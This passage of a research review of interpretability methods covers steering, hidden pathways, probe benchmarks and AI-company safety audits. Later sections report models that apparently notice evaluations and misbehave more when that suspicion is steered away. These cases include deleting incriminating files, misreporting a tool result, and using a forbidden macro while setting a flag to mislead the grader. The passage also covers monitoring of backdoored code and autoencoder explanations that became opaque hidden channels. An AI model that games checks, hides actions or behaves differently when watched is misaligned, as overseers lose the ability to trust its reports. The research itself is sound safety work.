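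| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Unknown–known direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Unknown–known direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |

The agreement latents did well on all three tests, and random sets of the same size had little effect. But the tests were easier for them than for the entity latents. Che and Li edited all 147 agreement latents together, at the last token and at the output of each of the model's six layers. The last layer's output at that token determines the next-token prediction, so a set of latents that captures enough of it is bound to score well. Each entity latent was tested alone, at one layer and at a token before the end of the question.

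The agreement result also depends on how the researchers write the values into the model. The usual method adds each latent's direction, scaled by the change they want. Because the directions overlap, running the sparse autoencoder on the edited activation doesn't return exactly the requested values. A second method adjusts the edit until it does. This more exact method did worse on two of the tests, with installation falling to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56, because the two methods change the residual stream differently, and later layers take that stream as input rather than the autoencoder's values.

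The Llama and Gemma directions are defined the same way but give opposite results, and a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two components that detect unknown names. If it declines when either one is active, installing one component's value makes it decline but removing one changes nothing, which resembles the Llama result. If it declines only when both are active, installing one does nothing but removing one stops it from declining, which is closer to the Gemma result.

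Rescue helps test this explanation. In the "both" model, rescue should have no effect after an upstream edit silences both components, because restoring one is not enough. Gemma's score of 0.09 fits well. In the "either" model, restoring one component should bring the behaviour back completely, so Llama's score of 0.26 is too low to fit. Perhaps the effects of the edit at layer 12 had already reached later tokens by layer 15, so restoring the direction at the name could not undo them. Che and Li also point out that later components may compensate for an edit, as in earlier work on self-repair, so the weak scores could understate what the directions do.

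### One token or the whole model

A control experiment on refusal shows how much the scope of an edit matters. Che and Li computed a direction in Gemma 2 2B from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or refuse. Setting the direction to its average value on the refusal prompts, at one layer and one token, raised refusals by 29 points. The tests can therefore detect an effect at natural values when there is one. Deleting the same direction gave very different results depending on where they did it:

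| Edit | Change in refusals |
|---|---|
| Set to its average on "answer" prompts, at one layer and token | −6 points |
| Set to zero, at one layer and token | −5 points |
| Deleted at every layer and token | −45 points |

Someone who ran only the first two edits might have concluded that the model barely uses the direction. The weak removal scores for the entity latents could similarly understate how much the model uses them. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction from Gemma 2 2B's weights, the model declined far fewer questions. The model may spread the signal over several tokens and layers, so an edit at the entity's name would leave later copies intact.

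The broader deletion is not decisive either. It affects everything the model does along that direction, including computations unrelated to recognising names, and zero may be an unusual value at some layers and tokens. The deletion shows that the behaviour depends on something along the direction somewhere in the model, but not that the latent's value at the name determines whether the model answers.

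The evidence that the unknown-entity latent is insufficient on its own is stronger than the evidence that the model doesn't use it. Removing a feature may have little effect if other components can do the same job, but installing such a feature should still have an effect. Neither removing nor installing this latent had much effect. The model might still need it together with other components, and installing it at a single token would not reveal that.

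### How an edit can create its own pathway

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines *hidden pathways* as parts of a model that are inactive on ordinary inputs but become active and influence behaviour under an intervention.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, gave the standard demonstration. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

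0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output is always x, and only the third value contributes to it. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*.

If we now run the network on 1 and copy in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect from copying the signal, yet the third value, which carries the signal, has not changed. The first value, which is disconnected from the output, differs between the two inputs, and the patch transferred part of that difference to the second value, which is normally dormant.

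Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small when it completed sentences with the indirect object. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying an activation's value along it changes the answer as intended. In an MLP layer that seemed to contribute little to the task, copying the value along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the right and wrong names, while copying the whole layer's activation increased the difference by 8%. When they dropped the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

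MLP layers are especially prone to this. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space are disconnected from its output. A direction that DAS found in the residual stream still worked after a similar check. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching there, which is also where Che and Li make their edits.

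In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They point out that the check can also rule out a correct direction. In the toy network, the third value is the true carrier, but removing the part of its direction that the output does not depend on leaves only 20% of the effect.

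That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Under the same rule, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect. If both directions are rescaled to length one, both keep their full effect. Under either rule, the check cannot identify the true carrier in the toy network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader complaint.

They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the MLP patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so shifting nearly half of the logit difference is a lot for one of them. The comparison with the whole layer seems more important than either point, because patching the learned direction has a large effect and patching the layer's complete activation does not. Makelov and colleagues could find such directions even after replacing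 the MLP's weights with random numbers, which makes it less likely that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel.

### When a part does more than the whole

A learned direction in the residual stream can also have a larger effect than the entire vector. The direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while copying the entire residual-stream vector removed 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains that if researchers split the change in an activation into perpendicular parts, the parts' separate effects add up approximately to the effect of the whole change. One part's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the rest of the change has the opposite effect.

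Distributed alignment search (DAS) tends to find directions that have a larger effect than the whole activation, because its usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a direction for making the intended answer more likely, however large its effect already is. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a learned direction just before the output moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess.

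A bigger effect is therefore not better evidence that the model uses a direction. The same is true of steering vectors that researchers choose for how strongly they change behaviour. A useful check is to compare the effect with that of copying the whole activation at the same place, because the copy involves no training. Che and Li did this in their test with common and rare names.

### Looking for hidden pathways in real models

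It is hard to tell how often interventions work through hidden pathways, because nobody knows the true mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by adding artificial pathways to four models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers then disabled the pathways to see which interventions depended on them.

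DAS readily found the planted pathways. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" came mostly through the pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from almost none to 76%. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers during training cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to less than 5%.

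The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen held later neurons within their usual ranges and measured how much of each intervention's effect disappeared. Standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons in at most 0.8% of successes for any method, model and task, including mean differences added at up to five times their ordinary strength. The main exception was a version of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on the agreement task looked suspicious.

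This is some evidence against assuming that every large edit works through an abnormal route. But the test rarely detected planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It caught at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on these pathways, compared with at least 80% for planted pathways with out-of-range neurons. It also covered only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

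Che and Li acknowledge a similar limitation in their tests. Setting a feature to a value from another input keeps that feature within its natural range, but the rest of the activation still comes from the original input, so the combination may be one that no ordinary input produces. Keeping the edited activation close to ordinary ones doesn't guarantee that the intervention works in the normal way either. On Liu and Chen's pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through planted pathways tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than those that succeeded in the normal way.

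### When control is enough

Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour may not care whether the model normally uses the feature. Makelov and colleagues make this point about fact editing. They showed that ROME's edits to an MLP layer are nearly equivalent to intervening along a single direction. Such an intervention can work through a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact, which helps to explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing did not find them. Using a dormant pathway is fine if the goal is to edit the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

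A developer who wants Gemma to decline more questions about unknown entities can steer with the latent if the steered model behaves well in tests. But the latent's behaviour on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to what steering will do, since a label based on values below 32 may not describe the effect of a value near 118. In Che and Li's replication, steering made the model decline 197 questions it had previously answered, but also answer 13 that it had previously declined.

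Evidence that the model uses a feature matters more when the aim is to stop a behaviour by removing its cause. The Llama direction is a promising way to make the model decline, because copying in an ordinary value has nearly the full effect. But removing the direction at the same token to stop the model declining would have changed the outcome on only 3% of the questions.

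## How does one tool fare when it is tested on several uses?

A few studies have tested the same methods on more than one use, and the ranking usually changes with the use. Most papers test their own method on their own task, so they can't show a developer whether a sparse autoencoder, a probe or a mean difference is best for every use.

In an early attempt at a common test, Bhalla and colleagues treated sparse autoencoders, lenses and probes as versions of one procedure, in which an encoder turns an activation into features, a person edits the features, and a decoder turns them back into an activation. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) cite this among several works that found a trade-off between controlling a model and preserving its capabilities. They also say it is one of several benchmarks that cover too few tasks, and they built a larger one.

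### AxBench

AxBench covers two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from labels that other researchers gave to sparse autoencoder latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that include the concept, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions served as negative examples. The detection test adds harder negatives that use a related word in a different sense, such as "bank" meaning a lender when the concept is river banks.

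Most of the interpretability methods use a single vector both to detect a concept and to steer. To detect the concept, they take the vector's dot product with the activation at every token and keep the highest value as the score. Wu and colleagues compute the AUROC of that score. To steer, the methods add the vector to the activations. Sparse autoencoders are an exception, since a latent has one vector for reading activations and another for writing to them.

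A judge model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning, but methods that read activations, such as the mean difference, were best at detection. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the mean difference at both tasks. ReFT-r1, a new method, was the only interpretability method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning at steering, and it also detected well. It trains one vector for both tasks at once. The vector scores tokens, and the highest scores set how strongly it is added to the model's activations. The vector is trained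 so that adding it makes the model more likely to write the positive examples.

Two features of the design may have put the sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage. First, if a latent's label is wrong, the benchmark tests the latent on a concept it doesn't represent. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried choosing the latent that best separated the training examples. This is a fair remedy for detection, but that latent may not be the best one for steering. Second, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a method trained on them could learn to distinguish the two models' writing. The harder negatives limit this advantage, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

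Hewitt cites later studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than the mean difference and damage the text less. The mean difference's rank in AxBench is therefore a poor guide to how well steering can work.

Prompting's lead over steering is harder to dismiss. Bas and Novak found that steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits and misaligned behaviour, but much lower on coherence, which they scored separately. Combining the scores with a harmonic mean would have penalised steering for its lower coherence.

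### Neurons as ready-made tools

The sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors in these comparisons all need training or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap tested whether the neurons a model already has could be used for the same tasks. An MLP neuron computes an activation from the text, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. The activation can therefore serve as a detector and the output vector as a steering vector.

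The neurons still have to be chosen, and a Claude agent or a simple similarity search did this using the passages on which each neuron was most active, an automated description, and a readout of what its output vector contributes to the model's answer. The readout matters because a neuron's inputs can be a poor guide to its effects. Shone and Dunlap point out that the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" to the answer, but the automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

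In open models, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. Training therefore helped detection more than steering, plausibly because correcting for noise helps a detector but does little for a steering vector.

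In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in several ways. Research agents described neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

A harder test was to predict the neuron's value at each token where it was strongly active. The researchers ablated the neuron and substituted the predicted values, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared exactly. But distinguishing the passages that most activate a neuron from random text takes only a rough idea of its subject, while replacing its values also requires knowing how strongly it fires. The judge could also use the descriptions to write text that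 made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

### Three behaviours on unfamiliar data

Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected best and the mean difference steered best for two behaviours out of three. They compared five probes. Two were mean differences, computed from the last token or from an average over tokens. Three were logistic regressions, using the last token, an average over tokens, or attention pooling. They steered with all but the two last-token probes.

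The probes were trained on simple examples. For deception, Llama-3.1-8B was given the start of a true statement after an instruction to be honest or deceptive. For high-stakes awareness, the examples were short synthetic requests about serious or trivial situations. For sycophancy, a professor in each example stated a belief, and the assistant either agreed with a false claim or told the truth.

On held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, the best probes had AUROCs of 1.000 for deception, 0.996 for high stakes and 0.976 for sycophancy. On other datasets, the best AUROCs fell to 0.722, 0.774 and 0.879, respectively. For high stakes, attention pooling worked best on the familiar data, but averaging worked best on real conversations.

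To measure steering, Bajwa and Poesio showed the model a transcript without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. Their main score is

effect = (steered − unsteered) / (with behaviour − unsteered)

where each term is the average probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and "with behaviour" means unsteered transcripts that do show it. A score of 1 means that steering changed the model's verdict as much as a real example would. Separately, they let the steered model write its own replies, which a judge model rated from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The table gives results on the unfamiliar datasets, with the verdict scores at the strongest positive setting.

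| Test | Best detector (AUROC) | Best at changing the verdict | Largest change in the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, 27 scenarios with a goal | Mean difference (0.992) | Mean difference (0.05) | 1.4 points |
| Deception, role-play | Logistic regression (0.706) | Mean difference (0.35) | 1.3 points |
| High stakes, real conversations | Logistic regression (0.774) | Mean difference (1.34) | 0.7 points |
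| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Mean difference, last token (0.879) | Logistic regression, attention pooling (0.77) | About 8.4 points |

The results in the last column weaken the claim that the mean difference steers best. On deception and high stakes, it was best at changing how the model judged other people's conversations, but all three directions had little effect on the model's own replies. The ranking is therefore of little use to a developer who wants to control the model's behaviour.

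For sycophancy, attention pooling did best on the main score, but the mean difference had a larger effect on behaviour. At a moderate strength, the mean difference raised the rating of the replies from about 1 to 9.4, far more than attention pooling did at any strength. However, at that same strength it moved the verdict in the wrong direction, and coherence was only 4.2 out of 10, compared with 9.2 at half the strength.

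The comparison also has weaknesses that could change the ranking. Bajwa and Poesio never tried steering with the best sycophancy detector, a last-token probe. They used the mean difference to choose the layers for both detection and steering, which slightly favours that method, and they averaged each rating over only 24 replies.

### From a good estimate to a good decision

In practice, people act on a probe's score or on an estimate of what an ablation will do. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) scores both the estimate and the resulting action. It tests *observers*, its term for methods that estimate something about a model's internal state or about the effect of an edit. Within each task, all observers are tested on the same unseen cases, and the same rule turns their estimates into actions. The benchmark reports estimation error separately from *loss*, which measures how bad the resulting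 actions are.

One task is to choose, from 13 heads in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, a set whose ablation lowers the logit difference by a target amount t, such as one logit, on every prompt. An observer uses the average effects of 160 sets of heads to predict the effects of others, and a selection rule picks the set whose predicted average is closest to t. The simplest observer adds up the effects of the separate heads. Including interactions between groups of heads reduced the average prediction error from 0.486 to 0.395 logits, but the sets chosen this way had almost the same loss as those chosen with the simple observer (1.015 against 1.016).

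A set with the right average effect can still be wrong on every prompt. The loss is the average of |Y − t|, where Y is how much the set lowers the logit difference on one prompt and t is the target. Suppose t is 1. A set that lowers the logit difference by 1 on every prompt has a loss of 0. Another set that lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the rest has the same average effect but a loss of 1. Even an observer that knew every average effect exactly would have picked the best set in only 3 of 30 cases.

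Erramilli then trained an observer to predict the loss directly. In a new test with a target of one logit, its choices had a loss of 0.891, compared with 1.093 for an observer that predicted averages from the same features and 1.000 for ablating nothing. When the target was half a logit, ablating nothing was better than either observer's choices. In Qwen2.5-7B, on a task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt, predicting the loss directly reduced the loss from 0.955 to 0.870.

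The task is artificial, since nobody needs to lower a logit difference by exactly one. It is still relevant to removing a behaviour, because an ablation that suppresses the behaviour well on average can leave it intact on some prompts.

Another task uses a monitor to decide how far to steer. The system keeps adding a direction until the monitor reports that the target has been reached. Let ê be the error that the monitor reports at the start, and m the amount by which the true value exceeds the monitor's reading at that point. Let g be the increase in the true value per unit of steering, and ĝ the increase in the reading. Once the reported error reaches zero, the true error is

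ê(1 − g/ĝ) − m

If the true value responds half as strongly as the reading and m is zero, half of the original error remains when the monitor indicates success. The formula assumes linearity, but in 12 small transformers trained for the test, the predictions of a version for a limited number of steps had a correlation of 0.952 with the final error. Bourrel and colleagues found a similar result in speech recognition, where steering changed a probe's reading almost completely without reducing the errors.

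### Perfect detection on a limited budget

Erramilli also tested monitors that can act on only a few cases. In one task, an assistant receives requests to read, delete or otherwise handle files, and half of the requests exceed the user's permissions. The system can block up to 10% of requests and send up to another 10% for review, so it can deal with at most two fifths of the unauthorised ones. An unauthorised deletion is more harmful than an unauthorised read.

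A probe on Qwen2.5-7B separated authorised from unauthorised requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but had a loss of 3.334. A score based only on the requested action, not on permissions, had a lower loss of 3.176, although using it interfered with some legitimate requests. Separating authorised from unauthorised requests did not require the probe to rank deletions above reads. Multiplying the probe's score by the severity of the action lowered the AUROC to 0.954 and the loss to 2.155.

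The probe turned out to be unnecessary, because multiplying severity by the model's own preference for answering "block" over "allow" gave a loss of 1.744, compared with 1.740 for an ideal score. Erramilli added this comparison after seeing the first results, but it is still a useful check on any claim that a monitor needs access to activations.

Activations did help in a task with backdoors hidden in code. Erramilli simulated a stream of submissions in which 1% contained a working backdoor and the system could inspect 2%. Each simulation had about 15 backdoors. The table gives each monitor's AUROC and the average number of backdoors it missed. One activation probe was given the code with no mention of monitoring, and the other was given the code with a request for a verdict.

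| Monitor | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe, code alone | 0.979; 2.7 | 0.944; 4.9 | 0.936; 6.6 |
| Activation probe, next to verdict request | 0.953; 3.9 | 0.969; 2.2 | 0.977; 2.0 |
| Classifier on the text | 0.868; 9.1 | 0.868; 9.1 | 0.868; 9.1 |
| Probe on SAE latents | – | 0.870; 9.1 | 0.811; 12.7 |
| Asking the model, short prompt | 0.786; 11.9 | 0.809; 14.9 | 0.876; 12.2 |

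The activation probes performed best in all three models, but the better place to read activations differed between models, even between the two Qwen models. Ranking monitors by AUROC did not always match ranking them by how many backdoors they caught. In Qwen3.5, asking the model had a slightly higher AUROC than the text classifier but missed three more backdoors on average. This can happen because AUROC covers the full range of scores, while only the top 2% mattered here. The latents may have done poorly in Qwen3.5 partly because the autoencoder came from the base version of the model. The attacks were stored, so they could not adapt to the monitor.

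ObserverBench shows that accurate estimates can lead to poor decisions within each use. It cannot show whether a tool that succeeds at one use will succeed at another, because no observer is tested on every task and Erramilli gives no overall ranking.

### Detection and steering side by side

None of these studies tested whether its detection and steering tool could also remove a behaviour permanently, so the comparison below covers only detection and steering. Bajwa and Poesio's steering results concern the model's verdicts on transcripts.

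| Method | Detection | Steering | Do the rankings agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Behind the best activation methods in AxBench; behind activation probes in ObserverBench | Best in AxBench | No |
| Mean difference | Among the best in AxBench; best for sycophancy in Bajwa and Poesio | Behind prompting, fine-tuning and ReFT-r1 in AxBench; best for deception and high stakes in Bajwa and Poesio | No |
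| Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | Best for deception and high stakes in Bajwa and Poesio | Last of three for all three behaviours in Bajwa and Poesio | No |
| ReFT-r1 | Competitive in AxBench | Competitive in AxBench | Yes, both good |
| SAE latents | Behind the mean difference in AxBench; behind raw activations in ObserverBench | Behind the mean difference in AxBench | Yes, both weak |
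| Chosen neurons | Usually behind trained classifiers in Shone and Dunlap | About level with trained methods in Shone and Dunlap | No |

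## How have AI companies used these tools in safety tests and investigations?

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests it in staged situations designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as a chance to delete incriminating files unseen. The results are a poor guide to real use if the model recognises the situation as a test and behaves better because of it. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. A model's answer sometimes mentions that the situation may be a test, but evaluation awareness could also affect the model's behaviour without appearing in the answer. Anthropic has steered and read its models' activations to find out how much evaluation awareness distorts test results.

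### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspicion

Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 artificial scenarios of this kind, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11%. But more than 80% of the time, the new model remarked that the scenario looked like a test. The score alone could not show whether training had improved the model's behaviour or the model had become better at spotting tests.

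Comparing versions of the model saved during training gave evidence for both explanations. The SAE latents that became more active on misalignment tests included ones labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". Those that became less active included one for "mystical", often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs, which suggests that the model had really improved.

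The researchers then collected 14 vectors that might represent suspicion of a test. Ten were SAE latents, and the other four came from pairs of prompts. For one pair, they took the activation at the end of a sentence describing the Assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation and subtracted the activation at the end of a sentence describing an ordinary conversation with a user. They reran the scenarios while steering against each vector at every token. They tuned the strength by trial and error to find the largest effect that did not badly damage the answers, and excluded answers that a classifier marked as garbled.

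| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, steered | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the staged temptations, every vector reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but most either left misbehaviour unchanged or raised it to between 1% and 5%. The widely repeated figure of 8% comes from the most effective vectors.

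As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE latents scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random latents reduced talk of tests less than the chosen ones did, and never caused misbehaviour. If each was run on the full set, about 1,000 answers contained no misaligned action, so it is hard to attribute the increase to disturbance alone. The control is less informative about the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not scale those to a common length.

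They also steered the model during longer conversations in which another AI model played the user and the environment. Several vectors increased behaviour that the auditing model rated as concerning, and the strongest effects were well above those of random latents. The increase came from the steered model going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios. It did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own, and its scores were no worse than those of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

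### Did the steering cause the misbehaviour?

Anthropic infers that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. This inference holds only if the vectors remove suspicion without otherwise making the model worse, and one published transcript casts some doubt on that. In it, the model reads an email warning that a compliance scan will soon expose its misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence first without leaving a log. The unsteered model refuses, but the steered model works through its routine tasks and then deletes the files without discussing whether it should. Unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually reason about it, so the steering may have impaired the model's deliberation as well as removing its suspicion.

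A vector could also combine recognising tests with behaving ethically. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the latents' labels refer to good or bad conduct. But the labels offer only limited reassurance, since suppressing the latent labelled "fake or suspicious content" might make the model less alert to fraud as well as to tests. One transcript counts against that explanation, because with this latent suppressed, the model acknowledged that using some private data would violate policy and used it anyway.

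The researchers looked for evidence that did not depend on steering. They sampled ten answers to each of the 100 prompts from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among answers that did not mention a test, the suspicion latents predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. As is often the case, steering along these latents changes the behaviour, but their ordinary variation explains little of it.

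The earlier version was also more sensitive to steering. Almost every vector stopped it from mentioning tests, and its misbehaviour rose more, sometimes exceeding Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model in ways unrelated to test recognition. That is plausible, but the final version might also represent suspicion in ways the 14 vectors don't capture, so steering may have removed less of it.

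The 8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use. It could be too high, because the scenarios were designed to be more tempting than ordinary work and the steering may have damaged the model's judgement. It could also be too low if the model still suspected it was being tested. The experiment does show that a score of zero depended partly on something other than good values, which was enough to justify building more realistic tests.

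### Can a model tell that someone is steering it?

Steering a model to suppress its suspicion that it is being tested could backfire if the model noticed the steering, since that would give it good reason to think it is in a test. To find out whether models can notice steering, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, added concept vectors to seven open models and asked whether the models detected an injected thought. Before any special training, the models reported an injected thought in at most 8.1% of cases.

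The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 500 concepts. A quarter of the examples contained either random noise or no injection, to teach the models when to say no. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named the concept in 71.2%. Two of the seven models detected half or fewer. None of the models reported an injection when there was none.

Gemma 2 9B's detection rate was close to zero at vector strengths below 1 and above 90% by a strength of 2. The model also detected vectors made by other methods if they pointed in roughly the same direction as mean differences, but it missed nearly all the others. It had apparently learned to recognise a family of directions rather than to notice that something was wrong.

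Detecting the steering didn't make the models less susceptible to it. When steered towards wrong answers to factual questions, the fine-tuned Gemma gave the intended wrong answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the original. The difference is partly because strong steering often made the original models too incoherent to give a usable answer. The fine-tuning also cut Gemma's score on a school mathematics benchmark from 82.8% to 13.0%.

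These results suggest that a model will seldom report being steered if it hasn't been trained to do so, which is mildly reassuring about the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. They don't settle the matter, because the researchers edited a single token, whereas Anthropic edited all of them, and because a model might respond to interference without reporting it.

### Turning activations into text

The Sonnet 4.5 researchers had to guess in advance which directions might matter. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) avoids this by describing an activation in ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built one from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the *verbalizer*, receives a prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding, and writes a short explanation of the activation.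 The other, the *reconstructor*, predicts the activation from that explanation alone.

If h is the activation, z the explanation and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7.

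A fresh copy of the model produces nonsense explanations because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists, which gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for explanations that led to accurate reconstructions, with a penalty that kept its writing close to normal text, while the reconstructor was trained on the new explanations. This raised the FVE to 0.6–0.8.

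### What the explanations surfaced in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model began using it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to have inferred from slight cues that the user was not a native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong corroboration because the explanations led to a specific prediction that anyone with the data could check.

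In another case, the model was supposed to calculate a sum with a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had given a different result. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how SAE latents affect an output, also showed that the early calculation influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

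The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports their account of where 491 came from. It gives less support to their claim that the model had no plan, which relies on the lack of references to deception in the explanations at earlier tokens.

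The method also revealed possible cheating in a training transcript from another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, but it used one and set a variable to indicate that it had not. The explanations described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had not written anything about misleading a grader.

### Measuring suspicion that a model never mentions

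Nobody can check directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how likely the model should be to believe this and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. They sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted a transcript as showing awareness if the explanation of at least one token indicated that the model recognised a test.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. This control matters because one flagged token out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake.

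Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered measured evaluation awareness or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations tested, although several differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness also changed the measure as expected. This steering result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the explanations could mention testing only because the vector was there.

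The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, the explanations showed less awareness than the model expressed openly. This is partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from a long answer, but explanations of tokens next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention the suspicion either. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare tests, and warn that a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

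### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false explanation

Training rewards an explanation for helping the reconstructor, whether or not the explanation is true. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The garbled text evidently carried information between the two copies in a form that no human reader could follow.

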